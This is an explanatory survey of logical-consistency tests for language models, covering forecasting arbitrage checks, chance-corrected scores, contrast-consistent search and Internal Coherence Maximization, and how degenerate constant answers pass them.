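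Paleka and colleagues tested the connection on questions whose answers became known in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. From these they built 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each check, and gave them to eight language models, with and without instructions to reason first. One model, o1-preview, got only 50 sets per check because of cost. The table gives the correlation between arbitrage violations and Brier scores, so a positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

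| Measure | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The two conditional checks, which exclude the constant 0.5, were the best indicators of accuracy on both sets of questions. But the And check, which no constant fails, also did fairly well, so excluding constants does not explain all the differences. The last row suggests that much of the link between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The frequentist metric gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25,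 the score for always saying 0.5, because including them would have made the correlations look stronger.

A correlation between models does not mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by adjusting its forecasts until the gambler could no longer profit from a particular check. On the news questions, four rounds of adjustment for Negation cut Negation violations from 0.036 to 0.004. But violations of Cond rose from 0.062 to 0.131, the average over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. A constant forecast of 0.5 passes And, but violations of And also rose, so the forecasts had not simply collapsed to 0.5. Adjusting for Paraphrase instead improved the Brier score to 0.175. Overall, they saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

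Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Improving accuracy doesn't improve results on every check either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it to forecast. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, by 67% on Consequence and by 75% on And, but rose by 46% on Negation. Any constant forecast passes Consequence and And, but only a constant forecast of 0.5 passes Negation. The model may therefore have become more logical in some respects and less in others, or it may have started leaning towards high or low forecasts whatever the question. Comparing its average forecast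 before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

More recent work separates consistency from accuracy more clearly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Moving its forecasts to a consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model with no special training also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Their own method, a model trained to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, left some violations but improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from information in the reasoning.

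Inconsistency can still be a useful warning about a particular answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on problems with known correct probabilities, using the law of total probability, which generalises ExpEvidence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Within every model, answers that broke the law by more tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Simpler checks were of little use because the models passed them almost everywhere. But a forecaster that gives A the same probability whatever the evidence also satisfies the law, as long as the probabilities of the possible pieces of evidence add up to 1.

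### Correcting for chance

Some rules are easier to satisfy by luck than others. Richardson and colleagues correct for this in ModelLog, a framework for testing models trained only to predict the next word of a text. They measure the probability that the model assigns to "fruit" after a phrase such as "Satsuma is a type of".

That probability is usually low even for a correct word, since many other continuations are possible. They therefore rescale it according to how many continuations are plausible under the model, and treat the result as the probability that the word is acceptable. In one example, a small model gave "airplane" a raw probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Rescaling turned these into 0.58 and 0.001.

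The next step is weighted model counting. List every way in which the words could be acceptable or not, multiply the probabilities for each case, and add up the cases that satisfy the rule. One of their examples concerns *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea, and the rule that if it is a flea, it is an insect. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03:

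| Case | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Flea and insect | 0.83 × 0.03 = 0.025 | Yes |
| Flea but not insect | 0.83 × 0.97 = 0.805 | No |
| Insect but not flea | 0.17 × 0.03 = 0.005 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.17 × 0.97 = 0.165 | Yes |

The three cases that satisfy the rule add up to 0.195. To find out how good that is, Richardson and colleagues work out a chance baseline by setting every probability to 0.5. Each case then has probability 1/4 and three of the four satisfy the rule, so the baseline is 0.75. The corrected score is:

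corrected score = (satisfaction − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A perfect model scores 1 and a model at the baseline scores 0. Here the score is (0.195 − 0.75) / 0.25, or about −2.2. The smallest Gemma-3 model, with 270 million parameters, gave "flea" 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, for a score of 0.94.

The baseline also gives a measure of how much a rule demands, which they call informativeness:

informativeness = −log₂(baseline)

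Informativeness is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Transitivity ("if p and q, then r") rules out one case in eight, so its baseline is 7/8 and its informativeness is 0.193 bits. Implication rules out one case in four and has 0.415 bits. An exclusive "or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true, rules out two cases in four and has 1 bit.

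### What the correction misses

The baseline describes a model that guesses, and for a guessing model the correction works exactly as intended. A model that gives everything 0.5 scores 0 on every rule. But putting other constants into the formula gives a different picture:

| Model | Implication | Transitivity | Exclusive "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.35 | −0.64 |
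| Always 1 (all-true) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Always 0 (all-false) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Certain of one world that obeys the rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The all-true model satisfies an implication with probability 1, so its corrected score is (1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 1. It also scores 1 on transitivity. The model never satisfies an exclusive "or", so its score there is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. Subtracting the baseline and rescaling cannot lower a perfect score, however easy the rule was to satisfy, so the correction removes the credit for guessing but not the credit for trivial and vacuous passes.

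A model that always gives the probability p scores (2p − 1)² on implication and −(2p − 1)² on exclusive "or", so a test with equal numbers of each would give every constant model an average of 0.

The corrected score also rewards confidence. Suppose a forecaster knows that an animal is either a mammal or a reptile but has no idea which, and gives each a probability of 0.5. These forecasts are coherent and would pass Paleka and colleagues' checks. Yet the corrected score for the exclusive "or" is 0, the same as for guessing, because weighted model counting treats the two statements as independent and so allows a 25% chance that both are true. With 0.7 and 0.3, which are equally coherent, the score rises only to 0.16. Richardson and colleagues chose the independence assumption deliberately, partly to keep the calculation manageable. Because of this assumption, a low positive score can reflect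 the forecaster's uncertainty.

### Why the smallest model scored highest

Richardson and colleagues applied the framework to 12 models from three families, using a set of tests called PROBCT. They generated the test items from WordNet and YAGO, two databases of facts, then used a language model to remove any that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false. Two of the five tasks use implication and transitivity. The other three use an exclusive "or" between a statement and its negation, between two categories (a golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile), and between two places (Paris is in Germany or in France).

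The table gives the percentage of items on which each model beat the chance baseline. The first two rows follow from the formula.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Categories | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-true or all-false | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
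| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

All the models did badly on negation. The all-true model would average 40% over the five tasks, outscoring three of the 12 real models, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Most surprisingly, transitivity fell from 81.0% for the smallest Gemma-3 model to 40.4% for the largest. Implication fell almost as far, and the other two model families showed similar declines. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners overall. They trace the fall to a change in which words the models give higher probability. On the implication items, the average probability of the more specific word, such as "flea", rose from 0.53 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.70 in the largest, while that of the broader word, such as "insect", fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

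For "satsuma", for example, the largest Gemma-3 model gave "mandarin" 0.62 and "fruit" 0.12, so it scored badly on the rule that a mandarin is a fruit. But someone who writes "Satsuma is a type of" is likely to continue with the more specific word, and a model that has learned this may still classify satsumas as fruit. The smallest model gave "mandarin" 0.03 and "fruit" 0.76, and it scored 0.97 mostly because it rarely met the rule's condition. This is nearly a vacuous pass, and the correction for chance did not remove it.

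Richardson and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had to support the true statements themselves. The smallest Gemma-3 model then fell behind the largest on transitivity, 40.8% to 45.1%. In the Llama family, however, the smallest model still outscored the largest, 64.5% to 51.3%, so vacuous passes cannot explain the whole pattern. This requirement would reduce the all-false model's score on transitivity and implication from 100% to 0%, but the all-true model would still score 100% on both because every statement in those two tasks is true.

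## When consistency becomes a training target

Few real models answer "true" to everything, so a test that such a model would pass may still be useful in practice. Training on such a test is much riskier, because training moves a model towards whatever answers satisfy the objective most easily, and a constant answer is often the easiest. Li and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they penalised BERT for breaking rules. Much of the improvement came from cases where the rules no longer applied.

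### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. CCS uses the model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute as it processes a text. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS gives the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, then gives each text a probability of being true, written p(yes) and p(no).

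The probe learns without any correct answers, by minimising this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The part in square brackets is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the confidence term, which is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. The formula gives these values:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
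|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the confidence term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have a perfect loss, just as a constant forecast of 0.5 passes the negation check. A probe that always gave 0 would have a perfect loss if the consistency term were removed instead. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. But if the probabilities are all 0 or 1, the term works as a "not both" rule, since it penalises giving 1 to both a statement and its negation but allows giving 0 to both.

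A probe that answers "yes" to every question, with p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 each time, still has a loss of zero. A step that Burns and colleagues take before training excludes this probe. To keep the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Their probe is linear, meaning that it scores a text by a weighted sum of its activations, so the two groups now have the same average score. CCS answers "yes" when the "Yes" text scores higher than the "No" text, which cannot happen for every question if the averages are equal. The subtraction therefore acts as a non-triviality condition, but it also prevents the probe from being right about a set of questions whose answers are all "yes".

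CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers averaged 83.7%. The loss does not determine which of the CCS probe's two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better choice.

### Consistent features that are not knowledge

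Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss allows far more than one constant. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let p(yes) be 1 and p(no) be 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. A probe that only checks whether the number of letters is even therefore has a loss of zero.

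They also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities for a question, p(yes) and p(no), with one minus their old values changes its answer but not the loss. Doing this for selected questions can turn any probe into one that gives any desired list of answers.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, many of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and in many training runs CCS perfectly separated prompts with "Banana" from prompts with "Shed". In another experiment, the prompt included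 the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than track her opinion as such.

The consistency term may not explain why CCS works when it does. CCS gave much the same answers as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores negation. Adding more rules of logic might not pick out the model's own beliefs, because a model that can simulate other people presumably represents their beliefs too, and those can be just as consistent.

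Later researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge, so it groups similar pairs of texts and normalises each group separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several other methods on data with distracting features, lopsided training sets or questions that have no objective answer, and found none reliable on any of the three.

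The lopsided sets show why excluding constants can be harmful. In one, 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands and 1% were malicious. A model that labeled every command safe would be 99% accurate, whereas a method designed for balanced sets would label many safe commands malicious.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) combines logical consistency with another criterion. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. ICM labels a set of claims "true" or "false" and then trains the model on those labels.

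The added criterion is mutual predictability. For each claim, the model receives all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to that claim's label. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can use to predict them, such as "true" for correct sums and "false" for incorrect ones.

The simplest such pattern is to give every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues point out that this inflates the score, so they subtract a penalty for breaking logical rules:

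total score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

The weight α starts at 50, which makes the penalty rather weak. Suppose there are 256 claims in 128 pairs, with exactly one true claim in each pair, and the model gives each sensible label a probability of 0.8, but gives "true" a probability of 0.99 once every other label is "true". Mutual predictability is then about −57 for the sensible labels and −2.6 for the constant ones. Multiplied by 50, the difference gives the constant labels an advantage of about 2,700 points. Breaking the rule for all 128 pairs lowers their score by only 256 points, even though the formula counts each pair twice. These probabilities are invented, but Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many inconsistencies, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

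The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any inconsistencies.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates an inconsistency, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest total score.
4. Keep the result if the total score has risen. If it has fallen, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
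5. Return to step 2. The search can also revisit claims that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and comparisons of two chatbot replies (Alpaca). The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on ICM's labels or on existing ones, with CCS for comparison.

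| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei later applied ICM to moral judgements in three datasets, where it beat both pretrained models and chatbots. But ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model did not associate the sun with quality.

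### What stops every label from being "false"?

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues give the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". This rejects all-true labels but permits all-false ones. Their rule for Alpaca, that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, also permits all-false labels. In an appendix example, however, they require the two Alpaca labels to differ, which rules out both all-true and all-false labels.

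In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe the rules in more detail after trying to reproduce the results. In their own GSM8K experiments, they mark only the most confident answer to a question as true, and only if the model leans towards "true" for it, so every answer can still be labelled false. On TruthfulQA, they report that both they and Wen and colleagues require two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their correct labels match. If the list includes both right and wrong answers to a question, this rule prevents them from all being labelled true or all being labelled false, but it relies on the answer key.

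| Task and version of the rule | All-true labels | All-false labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: different answers are not both true | Fail | Pass |
| TruthfulQA, as stated: different answers are not both true | Fail | Pass |
| TruthfulQA, as Shrivastava and colleagues describe it, for a question with right and wrong answers | Fail | Fail |
| Alpaca, as stated: A and B are not each better than the other | Fail | Pass |
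| Alpaca, as in the appendix: exactly one is better | Fail | Fail |

The TruthfulQA rule leaks information even when it permits a constant. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government, and several of the listed answers are wrong. Under the rule, these answers must be either all true or all false. Since they contradict one another, the model can easily infer that they are all false without using any facts about European cities. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that this leakage explains some of ICM's success on TruthfulQA.

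The search evidently didn't produce all-false labels on GSM8K, although no rule prevents them. About half the solutions are correct, so a model trained to call everything false would have been about 50% accurate, instead of the observed 77%. The random start probably helps, because eight random labels have only a 1 in 256 chance of all being "false". Seeing a mixture of labels probably also makes the model's predictions depend more on the mathematics.

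Wen and colleagues tested how much the rules mattered by removing them. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell moderately, and the search rarely gave every claim the same label. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, so the rules were essential there. It would be surprising if they had worked so well on Alpaca while allowing every claim to be labeled false, so the search probably used the stronger version from the appendix.

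Excluding constants didn't make the search stable. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. Constant labels could produce an accuracy of 46%, but so could varied, perfectly consistent labels that are mostly wrong. A count of the "true" labels would help distinguish these cases.

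Simpler methods had a similar problem. Shrivastava and colleagues nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K just by making the model's first guesses consistent and training on those. But with much larger training sets, some methods that kept generating new labels during training fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Generating the labels only once avoided the collapse. Another of their methods kept the 64 most confident "true" labels and the 64 most confident "false" ones in each round. This quota prevents the model from giving every example the same label, but it would also force errors on a lopsided dataset.

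### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why methods like ICM work. They use "coherence" in a special sense, for the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, taking them one at a time and conditioning each on those before it. Information theory connects this to length, because an ideal code needs −log₂ P bits to describe something of probability P. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description:

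description length = −log₂ P(all the answers together)

In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% are split equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the chips. Mayonnaise is not the most popular choice for either food, since each alternative has 35%. But mayonnaise on both is the most popular combination, with a description length of 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 for each of the others.

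ICM's mutual predictability is closely related but conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones. When Qiu and colleagues restate ICM in their own terms, they leave out the logical rules. Without those rules, something else must exclude constant answers, which have very short descriptions.

Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to every label in a list being "false", perhaps because it has seen such lists. It assigns the other 99% to sensible labeling, where each correct label has a probability of 0.9. Encoding the all-false list takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, regardless of its length. Encoding the correct list takes about 0.15 bits per label, or 39 bits for 256 claims. The all-false list is shorter from 44 claims onward, so selecting the shortest description would favor it even though the model initially gave it a probability of only 1%.

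The main theorem in the paper has some protection against this, because it assumes that some correct labels are available. It concerns a method that chooses the set of answers with the highest value of

accuracy on the N labelled examples − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here L is the description length and δ is the probability that the theorem's guarantee fails. For the same 256 claims, suppose δ is 5% and half the labelled examples are true. With 100 labelled examples, the correct list scores 0.35 and the all-false list scores 0.19. With only 20, the correct list scores −0.45 and the all-false list scores −0.19, so the correct list scores higher only when there are enough labelled examples.

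In practice, Qiu and colleagues often drop the accuracy term and look only for the shortest description. They argue that the pretrained model already contains the information from its training data, but they only conjecture that the two methods are equivalent. Their theorem about the best choice of model is also limited. They prove that the closest approximation to the source of the data gives the best worst-case guarantee, but it may not give the best results.

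Without the accuracy term, only the pretrained model's own probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues call its prior, can exclude a constant. They accept this dependence when they discuss whether their method might settle on a conspiracy theory. They argue that the prior makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, provided that the truth has a shorter description than an average set of answers drawn from the model. This condition does not exclude constants. In the example with 256 claims, the condition holds because the correct set of answers takes 39 bits and an average set takes about 119, but the all-false list takes only 6.6 bits.

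Qiu and colleagues found a similar tendency towards uniformity. They repeatedly regenerated a small Llama model's answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as context. Some early runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers, so they began drawing half of the new answers from the model in its original context. Accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In another experiment, which they call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. By the end, it answered all of them in an emotional style, describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

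The best evidence on whether a pretrained prior rules out constant labels comes from the experiment in which Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules. They used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. Its prior usually prevented constant labels on TruthfulQA, but almost never did on Alpaca.

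## Which non-triviality conditions to add

A pretrained model's own probabilities only sometimes rule out constant answers, so a tester who wants to exclude them has to add a condition to the test. A good condition rejects degenerate models but accepts every coherent model, including one that is wrong about the facts. It should also require as few known answers as possible, because verdict tests are meant for questions where nobody has an answer key.

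The table below shows the results of applying seven conditions to five degenerate models. The almost-all-true model answers "true" to everything except "Pip is a teapot". The negative-true model accepts every sentence that contains "not" and rejects the rest, so its answers would be true of a stone. All the results follow from the definitions.

| Condition | All-true | Almost-all-true | All-false | Affirmative-true | Negative-true |
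|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at least one sentence | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Never accept both a sentence and its negation | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Accept exactly one of a sentence and its negation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never accept both "Pip is a bird" and "Pip is a fish" | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Accept exactly one of a full set of alternatives, such as the days of the week | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
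| Reject "It follows that ..." after an invalid argument | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Judge one true and one false affirmative sentence correctly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Requiring rejections

A tester who doesn't know which sentences are true can still require a model to reject at least one. This requirement is fair only if the sentences cannot all be true together. If a test consisted of "Pip is a bird" and "Pip is an animal", a coherent model could accept both and fail the test. Including a sentence and its negation removes this problem.

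The almost-all-true model gets around the condition by rejecting a single sentence. One rejection rules out contradictions only if the model also accepts everything that follows from its other answers, and real models often don't. The rejection may not even change the score. On BeliefBank, a model that rejected only one sentence, which appeared in none of the rules, would score 70.3%, the same as the all-true model.

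A tester could require a model to reject more of the sentences, say at least 30%, but whether that is fair depends on how many sentences are false. In Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark's test about the parts of objects, 41% of the labelled statements are false, so a perfectly accurate model would pass. In the lopsided dataset from Canavan and colleagues, 99% of the computer commands are safe. A perfectly accurate model asked whether each command is safe would answer "no" only 1% of the time and fail.

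A minimum rejection rate has to be justified by the sample of sentences. If the sample consists of pairs, each containing a sentence and its negation, a coherent model can accept at most half of the sentences, whatever the facts are, so a minimum of 50% rejections is fair. But a model could also reach 50% by accepting both sentences in half of the pairs and rejecting both in the other half, so checking each pair is more informative than counting rejections.

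### A sentence and its negation

A test can require that a model not accept both a sentence and its negation. This condition excludes models that label all or almost all sentences true, without excluding any coherent model. It requires no answer key, but the paired sentences must be real negations. Some of the pairs that Ghosh and colleagues used are statements that name different winners of the same annual award, which can both be true.

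Requiring a model to answer "true" to exactly one of a sentence and its negation also catches a model that answers "false" to everything. This requirement is fair if the model may answer only "true" or "false" and the instructions explain that "false" means the sentence is false. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model can meet the requirement by guessing an answer to "The number is even" and giving the opposite answer to "The number is not even", whether or not the guess is right.

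The same requirement is wrong for a model that may answer "unknown", because the best answer about the stars is then "unknown" to both sentences. With three possible answers, a sentence and its negation can receive nine combinations:

- Three are coherent: true and false, false and true, and unknown twice.
- Two are contradictions: true twice and false twice.
- Four combine "unknown" with a definite answer. The model has not contradicted itself, but it has failed to draw an immediate consequence.

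A tester who allows "unknown" as an answer should count contradictions and missed consequences separately. The tester also has to report how often each model gives a definite answer, because a degenerate model that answers "unknown" to everything never makes either mistake.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether they could verify each claim and, separately, whether they could refute it. A model that can do neither has in effect answered "unknown". For the claim that America was discovered in 1492, one model replied that it could do neither because the answer depends on whether earlier arrivals count.

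Overall, the models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims, and did neither for between 11% and 20%. These rates varied widely between companies. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's models did both for 59.0% of the claims and neither for about 0.1%, while Anthropic's did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. If the condition forbids only verifying and refuting the same claim, OpenAI's models fail three times as often as Anthropic's. If it requires exactly one of the two, the failure rates are 59% and 50%. Most of the difference disappears because "I can't tell" now counts as an error.

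Allen and colleagues also report coverage, the share of claims on which a model gave a definite verdict. On difficult science questions, the larger models averaged an F1 of 0.70 on their definite verdicts and 0.63 when they had to call every claim true or false. But coverage was only 59%. The models had dropped the claims on which they were conflicted or ignorant, which were probably the harder ones, so the two F1 scores are not directly comparable.

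### Rules about content

As in the test for Pip, only a rule about content can catch the affirmative-true and negative-true models. The rule "Nothing is both a bird and a fish" catches the affirmative-true model but not the negative-true one.

A full set of alternatives catches both models that call every affirmative sentence true and models that call every one false. Suppose the test contains seven sentences, "The Battle of Hastings took place on a Monday" and so on through Sunday. Exactly one is true, so any model that gives all seven the same answer fails. The tester doesn't need to know which one is true.

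This condition can lower a model's expected accuracy when it must answer "true" or "false". A model with no information about the day would get six of the seven sentences right by answering "false" to all of them, but those answers cannot all be correct. The condition forces it to pick a day, and on average it would then get fewer sentences right. The tester can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as an answer or asking for probabilities. The tester also has to be sure that the alternatives are exclusive and complete, which is easy for days of the week but harder for kinds of animal.

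### Invalid arguments

A test could include the invalid inference "Pip is an animal, so Pip is a bird" to catch models that accept too much. But it would be a mistake to penalise a model for accepting both the premise and the conclusion, because Pip may be a sparrow, in which case both are true.

The tester must therefore ask about the argument itself, for example whether it follows from "Pip is an animal" that Pip is a bird. The test then becomes a reasoning test with an answer key, but a program can produce the key from logic alone, as LogiConBench's program does when it selects items with at least one impossible labelling. A model that always answers "It follows" fails this test, but the test must also include valid arguments to catch a model that always answers "It doesn't follow".

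The mix of correct answers determines what a constant reply scores. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tests models on sets of statements whose truth depends on one another in a circle. It has 36 sets for each of four correct answers: true, false, underdetermined and inconsistent, so any constant reply scores 25%. But its main analysis uses only 56 of the sets, 31 with the answer "true" and 25 with "false", and a model that always replied "true" would score 55% on those. A subset of a balanced test may therefore be unbalanced. *Phantom Paradoxes* also counts unreadable replies in every total, so a model cannot raise its score by failing to answer.

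A model that recognizes every invalid argument in a test may still give incoherent verdicts of its own, just as a student may know that an argument is bad and still hold contradictory opinions about its subject.

### A few known answers

Requiring correct answers to two sentences is enough to rule out all five models in the table, provided that one sentence is true, the other is false, and neither contains "not". The meaning of each sentence alone should settle whether it is true, as with "Pip is as tall as Pip" and "Pip is taller than Pip", so that the test doesn't fail a coherent model that is mistaken about the world. "Paris is in France" is unsuitable because a model could place Paris in Germany and still be coherent.

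Such easy sentences have the same weakness as the token rejection, because a model could reject obvious absurdities and accept everything else. A better test would scatter several sentences whose truth value is known among the others and make them look similar.

The number can still be small. Suppose the test contains m known true sentences and m known false ones, and a model answers "true" at random with probability r, regardless of the sentence. The probability that it gets all of them right is

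[r(1 − r)]ᵐ ≤ (1/4)ᵐ

With five of each, this is at most 1 in 1,024. Ten known answers are therefore enough to detect a model that guesses at any fixed rate, but not one that recognises the easy sentences.

If a test forces the model to answer, it is reasonable to require the model to accept exactly one of each sentence and its negation, to include some full sets of alternatives, and to add about ten items with known answers. If the test allows "unknown", the tester should forbid only contradictions and outright violations of exclusions, keep the items with known answers, and report coverage.

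### How bad is one contradiction?

A model that contradicts itself once in a thousand pairs of sentences still rejects many sentences. Whether it should pass depends on what the test is meant to exclude, which logicians disagree about.

Paraconsistent logicians reject explosion, the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), they replace the demand that a theory contain no contradictions with the weaker demand that it be non-trivial, meaning that it not contain every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that they can call a theory inconsistent without calling it absurd, since an inconsistency may only need repair or further study.

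One of their examples is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which an electron orbits the nucleus without giving off energy. But the model also relied on Maxwell's equations, under which an orbiting electron must give off energy. Despite this contradiction, physicists continued to draw only some conclusions from the model, rather than any conclusion they liked.

In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions from data supplied by many people, some of which will conflict. With classical logic, one typing error about a football score could let the computer derive any answer to any question. Belnap's computer instead records grounds for a sentence separately from grounds against it, so a sentence can have either, both or neither.

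Allen and colleagues built a computer of this kind that used a language model as its source of information. They gave it 228 statements about medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. In 92 cases the system found a conflict, such as an inference that opioids are not addictive. Under classical logic, any one of these conflicts would have implied every other statement. Here they did not spread, so a pharmacist could look at each one.

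Graham Priest goes further and holds that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. His best-known example is "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is. Dialetheism is different from trivialism, the view that everything is true. The all-true model answers as a trivialist would, and Priest would also count it as failing.

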